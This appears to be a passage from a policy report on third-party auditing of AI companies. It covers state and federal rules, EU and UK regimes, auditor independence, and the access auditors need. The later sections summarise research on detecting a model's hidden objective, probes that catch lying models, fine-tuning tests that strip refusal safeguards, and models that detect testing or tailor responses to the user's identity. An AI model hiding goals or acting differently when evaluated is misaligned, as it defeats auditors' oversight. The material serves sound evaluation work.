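AB 1405 requires auditors to register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without doing so. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That definition covers far more than frontier developers, so a firm that checks whether the CV company complies with California's rules might have to register. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts such an audit without registering, and the agency may need to clarify whether that includes a company's own internal auditors.

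To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies a description of its services, its certifications and its standard procedure. It doesn't have to pass an examination. The law requires auditors to assign people with the necessary skills, but doesn't make the agency check those skills before it issues a registration number.

A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting a job at the client only during an audit, whereas an earlier draft barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months afterwards. The auditor's report must disclose any important gaps in the evidence. It goes to the client, which does not have to publish it. The agency can remove auditors that break the rules, after giving them a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.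 Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

AB 1405 refers to "widely recognized industry standards" for the content of an audit, to the extent that suitable ones exist. Few such standards exist for frontier AI, so the agency may have to write more detailed rules, which the law allows but doesn't require.

California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Latham & Watkins note that both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but neither requires an audit. California will therefore regulate auditors that SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire. Virginia's legislators have also considered a bill on outside verification of AI, HB 797.

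### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI.

Under the accord, the companies promised four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by their boards. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

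The accord had no dates, but in December the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

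The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must finish the standards that the auditors will probably apply. This need not cause problems if the auditors wait for the standards before they start testing. However, each company writes its own standards and could set them at a level it already meets. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

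The accord could still help the companies that Illinois law covers. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers try an audit before the law requires one. If a developer hires an auditor in December 2026, the auditor could check the developer's framework during 2027 and identify which records are missing while there is still time to start keeping them.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would bar developers from releasing a model without taking part in the testing. Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January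 2027 will lapse.

A federal rule could also come from the White House, which is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine. Developers can comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal rule that the state recognises as equivalent. To qualify, the rule would have to require outside audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The accord doesn't qualify in its present form because it doesn't require anything.

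### What the EU code asks of outside evaluators

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks. They can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025.

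The code's chapter on safety and security asks providers to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each such model, in addition to their own tests. Providers must give these evaluators enough access, information and time. A provider may do without them in two cases:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through a full assessment. Among other conditions, it must score no higher than the earlier model on the relevant benchmarks, so a developer's most capable new model will rarely qualify.
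- The provider searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception makes the code easier to comply with while evaluators are scarce, but a provider might also fail to attract suitable applicants because it offered poor terms. Illinois has no such exception.

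The code mainly calls for capability tests, whereas Illinois calls for a compliance review. An evaluator under the code might test how much a model helps with a cyberattack, but would not need to check whether managers followed their own procedures. An auditor in Illinois might read every procedure without testing the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it suspects systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the largest penalty for a single violation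 in Illinois.

| Regime | Trigger | Auditor | Criteria | Publication | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue, from 2028 | A competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | Section 10 of the Act and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
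| California SB 813 | None, since it is voluntary | An organisation that the state has designated | Methods that the organisation proposes | The organisation reports on its methods each year | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | An audit of controls needed under state law, from 2029 | Any registered auditor | Industry standards, where they exist | None required | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |
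| White House accord | The company's signature | An external auditor that the company hires | Probably the company's own standards | None in the December deadlines | None |
| EU code and AI Act | A model with systemic risk | A qualified independent evaluator, with two exceptions | The code's rules for model evaluations | A report to the AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |

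### Can a law create its own auditors?

Opponents of these laws say legislators are regulating a profession that does not exist. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, she warned that a register without clear standards would lead to audits of doubtful quality and "breed distrust".

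The objection is stronger in Illinois, where developers will have to hire an auditor. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed the standards known by that name to audit financial statements. Latham & Watkins expect the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

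The number of people needed may be small too. METR's study of one risk at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If a full Illinois audit took four times as long, or about 110 person-weeks, and ten developers needed one, 24 people working 46 weeks a year could do all the audits. Finding that many suitable people by 2028 looks difficult but possible, especially as firms that already audit cybersecurity could train some of them.

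Supporters argue that few firms will train such people until somebody has to hire them. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which businesses could not do without. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. By then, auditors the six companies hire under the accord could have a year's practice.

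Experience elsewhere supports the argument only in part. New York City's hiring law created a market for bias audits, but the State Comptroller later questioned the quality and independence of some of them. In the EU, a long lead time did not ensure that member states were ready to designate notified bodies. A legal requirement seems able to create a supply of auditors, but someone else has to ensure that their audits are good.

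Illinois's SB 315 does not set up a register of auditors or a way to strike off bad ones, and the developer decides which auditors are competent. California will have such a system, but its criteria for expert auditors are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement starts, and its register may not open until a year later.

The lack of an AI auditing profession is still a weak reason to postpone the Illinois audits. Much of the work SB 315 requires is comparing a developer's promises with its records, which an experienced auditor could do with the help of a few specialists. The Act does not require auditors to judge whether a model is safe, which would need standards that nobody has agreed on.

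The first audits will probably vary in quality. Illinois's emergency management agency can respond by recommending changes in its first report under the Act, which it must publish by 1 January 2029. It could propose that developers choose their auditors from the organisations that California has designated by then.

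## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

In Illinois, each large frontier developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Employers do the same under New York City's hiring law, and so do companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This arrangement is normal in most industries, but it gives auditors a reason to please the companies they examine.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

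Accountants distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence influences her conclusion. She is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the circumstances would see no serious reason to doubt that. Suppose the CV company's bias auditor is married to its head of sales. She may judge the ranking tool honestly, but an employer that knows about the marriage can't tell whether she did. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so most rules on independence restrict her circumstances.

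Payment is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Many rules forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues consider this insufficient because an auditor may still think that future work or access depends on a favourable report. For example, METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but it would need the company's consent to do another.

Credit ratings provide some evidence on whether the source of payment affects an assessor's judgement. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

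An auditor who also consults for the company she audits has more income to lose and may end up judging her own advice. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. In an AI example from Desai, a firm helps design a developer's safety controls and is then hired to evaluate them.

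People also move between developers and auditors. An engineer who leaves a developer to audit it may have to examine her own work. She may also still own shares in the company, which are hard to sell quickly if it is private. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer one day has a reason to be lenient. Familiarity can also make auditors lenient, even when no money or job is at stake, because people find it hard to write harshly about colleagues they like.

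Finally, the company can choose its auditor. The CV company could talk to three firms and hire the one that sounds most lenient. Even if all three are honest, the most lenient would win the most clients and the strictest might go out of business.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose half the plants in each region at random and changed four things about those plants' audits.

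| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The scheme assigns an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat fee that covers the measurements and a modest profit |
| Checks | Very little oversight | An independent agency repeats a random 20% of the readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, the auditor's pay depends on accuracy |

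To check the ordinary audits, the researchers also had the agency repeat readings at some of the other plants. The comparison showed that 29% of ordinary audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low readings.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed scheme, so the improvement seems to have come from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

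Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Gujarat had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. However, plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and a proper audit of most of these plants would have cost more, so some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

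Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Outside the randomised comparison, they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The repeat checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutant in the same place, usually within a couple of weeks. A second auditor could similarly check a bias audit by recalculating the ranking tool's impact ratios from the same records. Checking METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models would be much harder, because METR's own figures varied so widely with the choice of method that a different answer would not show carelessness or dishonesty.

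Random checks also deter cheating better when each auditor does a lot of work. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that the agency checks at least one is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An auditor with one frontier developer as a client would produce one report a year, and that report would have only a 20% chance of being checked. A body overseeing audits of perhaps ten developers would therefore do better to recheck part of every audit than to repeat a few in full.

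Even an honest report has little effect unless someone acts on it. Gujarat's regulator punished plants when it had evidence of serious violations, but New York City's hiring law doesn't require employers to act on a poor impact ratio, even an accurate one.

The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are paid, chosen and checked can change what the same auditors report. It does not give a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be in AI audits, particularly those that depend on judgement.

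### The EU's audits of online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, has already created a large market for compulsory audits of companies that use AI. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the law, including those on how it recommends content and protects children. They must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants give.

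Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows the auditor to give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The report goes to the European Commission, which can take enforcement action.

The DSA also has rules on independence, though the company still chooses its auditor. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the company other services related to the matters under audit during the 12 months before or after the audit, and may not do the company's DSA audit for more than ten years in a row.

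Large accountancy firms did much of the early auditing under the DSA. The reports listed in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) include EY's audits of Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Snapchat and Pinterest. EY was also the financial auditor of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The DSA permits one firm to do both jobs, but a harsh report on a platform could then put the firm's much larger business relationship with the platform's owner at risk.

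*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which the companies published in late 2024. It compared how the auditors handled the same rules on recommendations, advertising to minors and adverts based on sensitive data. The auditors' methods and outcomes were inconsistent, and their technical work often lacked depth.

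Part of the problem was that the DSA requires platforms to explain the "most significant" factors behind their recommendations in "plain and intelligible language" but defines neither phrase. Platforms and auditors had to interpret these criteria themselves, so two auditors could reach different opinions about similar explanations without either making a mistake.

The auditors also used a general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, with methods borrowed from financial auditing. They read documents, interviewed staff, observed procedures and repeated some of them. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit controls that stay the same over time, whereas a recommendation system responds to each user and changes constantly.

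Relying on the platform's own information can also mislead an auditor. Earlier research cited by Solarova and colleagues looked at TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them. An auditor who checked only that every video had an explanation would have missed these false explanations.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and observe how the system responds. For instance, to check compliance with the ban on profiling minors to target adverts at them, an auditor could create accounts for fictional 15-year-olds with different interests and see whether the adverts match those interests.

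These findings do not show that the platforms' money influenced the opinions, because an auditor paid by the state could have used the same weak methods. Solarova and colleagues discuss the risk of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. But no agency repeats a random fifth of the tests, as happened in Gujarat, so outsiders have no good way to tell a lenient auditor from one with poor methods.

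The United Kingdom separates the choice of auditor from payment. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can require a report by a "skilled person" to help it investigate a company or understand the risks of its service. The company pays for the report, but Ofcom either appoints the skilled person or has to approve the one the company uses, so the company can't choose a lenient one on its own. These reports are occasional, so they could not simply replace annual audits.

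### Matching safeguards to threats

Brundage and colleagues recommend most of the common safeguards. None of them deals with every threat to independence.

| Safeguard | Threat it mainly addresses | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of financial and advisory ties | Payment, consulting and shareholdings, which readers can then take into account | The ties themselves |
| Standard contract terms | Shopping for an auditor who will accept a narrow scope or poor access | Shopping for a lenient one |
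| Cooling-off periods between jobs | Job moves | Friendships with former colleagues |
| Rotation of auditors | Familiarity, and the hope of keeping a client indefinitely | The wish to keep the client until rotation |
| Pooled payment | Dependence on the client's money | The company's choice, unless somebody else assigns the auditor |
| Accreditation | Incompetence, and conflicts of interest that the accreditor checks for | Poor work by an accredited auditor |
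| Review of auditors' work | Biased or careless reports, whatever the cause | Cases where experts can reasonably disagree |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to put in place. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and Desai wants them to do so before work begins. Contracts between developers and evaluators are currently usually confidential, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Even with disclosure, a reader who learns that an auditor earns half her income from one developer still doesn't know how much less to trust her report.

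In other fields, rules limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Such a limit would be difficult to meet in frontier AI. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, but only six companies signed the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could also take work outside frontier AI.

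Cooling-off periods rule out most of the experts when most have recently worked for a developer. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no shares in the company. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could be in charge in name only while someone else does the real work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

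People in finance have long disagreed about whether companies should have to rotate auditors regularly. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, after the Enron scandal, but Congress did not adopt it. A new auditor brings a fresh view but needs time to learn how the company works, and a frontier AI developer may change a lot in that time.

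Pooled payment goes further than the other financial safeguards, especially if the pool's manager also assigns the auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Under the accord's timetable, the six companies are due to hire their auditors by the same date in the usual way, with each company paying its own auditor.

The usual model for reviewing auditors' work is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for frontier AI. It would set standards, inspect audits, withdraw credentials from bad auditors, and sometimes have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. To keep the body from serving the industries it oversees, many of its board members would come from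 outside both AI and auditing. Several governments could appoint members so that no single one controlled it.

Accreditation is easier to set up, and accreditation bodies already assess the firms that issue ISO certificates. California will also designate expert auditors and register others, while the accord doesn't define who qualifies. But many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports despite being certified, so accreditation probably works best when a reviewer can revoke it.

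Auditors may also need protection from the companies they audit. If a critical report caused a developer's share price to fall, the developer could sue a much smaller auditor, so auditors may refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour limited legal protection for audits done in good faith. Protection that is too broad could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable when something goes wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

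### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei wants AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and he sees the evaluators as the main way to verify that they do.

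Anthropic already publishes long reports on its models and their risks. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei acknowledging that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator could notice an omission that nobody would think to mention to a visitor.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-level access. It said it was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.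 It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

Critics think close contact will make the evaluators less willing to criticise. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to go to staff drinks on Fridays, enjoy them, and come to see the people they assess almost as friends.

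*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, which would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, but they still exist.

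Amodei compares the evaluators with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. They also risk becoming too friendly with the staff, but they work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A law could prevent a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report, but it would also need to settle who chooses the evaluators.

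Chiodo himself gives a good reason for auditors to stay in close contact with developers. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer could tell an evaluator in two minutes which test result worried the team, but an outsider with the complete files might never find it.

The Gujarat experiment offers some evidence that social ties don't have to determine what an auditor reports. Its auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, although Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological work suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. However, the Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while an evaluator at Anthropic may spend months at the company.

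Audits could keep much of the benefit of close contact if one group gathered the evidence and another judged it. Staff embedded at the company would collect the evidence and rotate out after, say, a year. Colleagues who had never worked there would write the conclusions, and a reviewer could check these against the evidence. This would take more people, and Gyges already considers METR too small for the job.

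### The skills a team needs, and who has them

Few individuals could audit an AI company alone. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can examine that role's work. Brundage and colleagues list AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the minimum expertise, with further specialists for particular risks.

Neither technical nor assurance expertise is enough for a whole AI audit. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. A biologist would have to judge whether the test questions cover the difficult steps, and a machine learning researcher would have to judge whether the tests showed the model's full ability. A security specialist would try to get past the safeguards. Someone with audit experience would check whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether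 managers saw the results before release. Desai, whose firm employs assessors, makes a similar distinction between technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence.

A smaller team would be enough for the CV company. A statistician, a software engineer and someone who knows employment law could probably cover the ranking tool, and many countries have plenty of each. The shortage is likely to be much worse for frontier AI, where many of the people with the right technical skills work for the developers or own shares in them.

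Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with small specialist ones, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole report. They also suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and may need the income. Their proposed accreditation scheme would have a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work.

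The number of qualified auditors could grow quickly without audits getting any better, so a scheme should also measure quality. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same evidence and seeing whether they reach similar conclusions. If one team considered the biological safeguards adequate and another considered them useless, the profession would need to improve its methods before adding more auditors.

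### The UK's plan for a profession

The United Kingdom has tried to develop AI auditing as an industry and a profession. Its government uses the broader term "AI assurance", which also includes testing, impact assessment and selling software for both. In November 2024 it estimated that 524 firms in the country sold such products or services and employed about 12,500 people. Only 84 of them specialised in AI assurance, so these totals are a poor guide to how many people could examine a frontier developer.

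In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The government planned to bring together a group of professional bodies, standards organisations and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need, as first steps towards a scheme to certify or register individual professionals. The group would also work out what information companies should give assessors. The government set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

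The plan starts with auditors because there are not yet enough agreed methods to certify audits. That seems sensible, and a recognised qualification would help employers who can't tell a competent bias auditor from a bad one. It would do less to prevent conflicts of interest, because a qualified auditor can still depend on her client's money, and a client could avoid a voluntary code by hiring someone who hasn't signed it.

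## What auditors need to see and how long a finding lasts

Even a qualified, independent auditor can report only on what she sees, which the company usually decides. Her findings describe the system as it was when she examined it, and the company may change it the following week.

### Five kinds of access

Suppose an outside auditor examines the CV company's ranking tool. The company could give her up to five kinds of access.

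| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Querying the system | Does the score drop when she changes only the candidate's name? | Do customers get the same version that she is testing? |
| Seeing its internals | Does the model infer candidates' ages, although nobody supplies them? | Do reviewers ever overrule the score? |
| Retraining or modifying it | Could a customer remove a safeguard with a little extra training? | Has any customer done so? |
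| Reading documents and logs | Which version scored a candidate on 3 May? | What did the staff know but never write down? |
| Interviewing staff | Which test result worried the engineers before release? | How often is the tool wrong? |

Researchers call querying "black-box" access because the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. With "white-box" access, she can also see the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it calculates while processing a CV. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, logs, training data and custom retraining. Higher AI Assurance Levels require more of this non-public information, but Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often get only black-box access to frontier models, at the developer's discretion.

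Retraining a model can help auditors check whether its safeguards are easy to remove. For example, if a developer has trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, an auditor could retrain a copy on a small set of examples to see whether the refusals disappear. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses this test as an example of how access to the weights helps. The test matters most for models that customers can retrain themselves.

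### When queries are not enough

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, auditors have many more ways to attack a model, and they can inspect its internal workings and retrain it to bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) builds on this argument and says that such access makes evaluations more accurate.

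Researchers have since tested this argument in an auditing game, where teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only send queries did not. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite this result in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and study how much access helps with different tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the probes' access, size and number of queries.

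The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average results for two groups, much as a bias auditor does. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by four to ten percentage points, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only one to three. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough of them can measure it without seeing the internals.

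In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input. The CV company could do something similar by giving the auditor a young candidate's score when she submitted an older candidate's CV. The false answers looked plausible, so a probe given only the answers did no better than chance, however many answers it received. A probe that was also given the model's internals picked out the false response from a pair of one honest and one false response about 69% of the time on average.

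The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Without access to internal layers, a probe trained on 3,000 replies could tell a lie from an honest reply 90% of the time. With access to one internal layer, it reached 92% after 100 replies and 98% after 3,000. However, probes with full access averaged only 67% on new kinds of lie, even when they scored 99% on the kind they were trained on. An auditor who relied on such a probe would need to know what kind of lie to expect.

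The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, so the exact figures will not apply to a frontier model. But the experiment suggests that the auditor and the company should agree on what the audit needs to find out before they negotiate access. A bias auditor could reasonably accept more queries instead of the CV company's model weights, but more queries would not help an auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers, because the company could swap in plausible answers to those too.

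### Protecting secrets during an audit

Companies limit auditors' access partly for security, since criminals could get hold of a stolen model. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries can help a rival copy a model or extract some of its training data. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models, and the privacy of the people whose data they hold. Finally, legal privilege normally lets a company keep its discussions with its lawyers out of court, and the company might lose that protection by showing privileged documents to an auditor.

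Technical measures can address several of these risks. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run tests through a controlled connection or at its offices. The CV company can protect candidates' privacy by having the auditor analyse their records on the company's computers and take away only the totals. It could also remove the candidates' names, but then the auditor could not check whether the tool reacts to names that suggest a particular ethnicity.

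Auditors can also restrict what their own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they use codenames when they discuss it. This makes leaks less likely but leaves fewer colleagues to check the work.

Some proposed contract terms would restrict auditors more. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators embedded in their offices could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Engineers may speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is listening. The ban on simultaneous work might require METR,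 which assessed four companies at once in early 2026, to use a separate team for each.

### Who decides what to remove

An auditor who has seen the evidence may still be unable to publish it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

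She seems to have been right about the commercial part. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The article relies on two people who knew about the talks. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

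According to Stan, Anthropic replied that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish. A firm new to the work must get Anthropic's sign-off on its reports until the firm understands the models. A new firm that needs the work is probably the least able to object. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may disclose any large cuts.

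Even a company acting in good faith will face hard cases, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. For example, an auditor would need to report a new training method that makes a model much more capable, but the company would want to keep it from rivals. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such cases lead to arguments and redactions.

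Readers of an audit report can check whether the auditor has marked where the company removed material, even though they can't see the material itself. In its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Readers of that report therefore know roughly what kind of evidence is missing. If a report doesn't mention redactions, the company may still have made some.

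A redaction statement also doesn't cover evidence that the auditor never obtained, such as answers to questions outside the agreed scope. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, in which three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved. An auditor should therefore list the requests that the company refused as well as the passages it removed.

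### Models that recognise who is asking

An auditor with good access can still get misleading results if the system behaves differently for her than for other people. Many models can detect when they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that it was being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts in which leading models were good at distinguishing tests from real conversations.

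In August 2026, the non-profit AI lab Transluce published evidence that models also respond to the identity of the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, presented Claude with 280 users, one at a time. They comprised 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 invented members of the general public. Claude could see each user's name, email address and a short description of their work. The tasks themselves stayed the same:

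- choose an action in an ethical dilemma, then say how likely it would be to act that way
- estimate its chance of solving a hard problem
- grade an answer out of 10
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

On average, the well-known AI people made little difference. Compared with its results for the general public, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. The differences were too consistent to be due to chance. It refused requests about as often as before.

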